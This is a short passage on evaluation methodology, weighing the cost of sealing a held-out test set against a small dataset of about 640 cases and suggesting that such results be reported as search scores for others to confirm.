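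Where a simulator can produce new cases, creating a sealed test set takes only computing time. The objection to sealing data is strongest for a small dataset that nobody can extend. In a dataset of about 640 cases, sealing 128 weakened the search and still left a test set too small to show whether a 2% difference was real. A team with so little data may do better to use all of it for the search, report the result as a search score, and let someone who can collect new cases confirm it.
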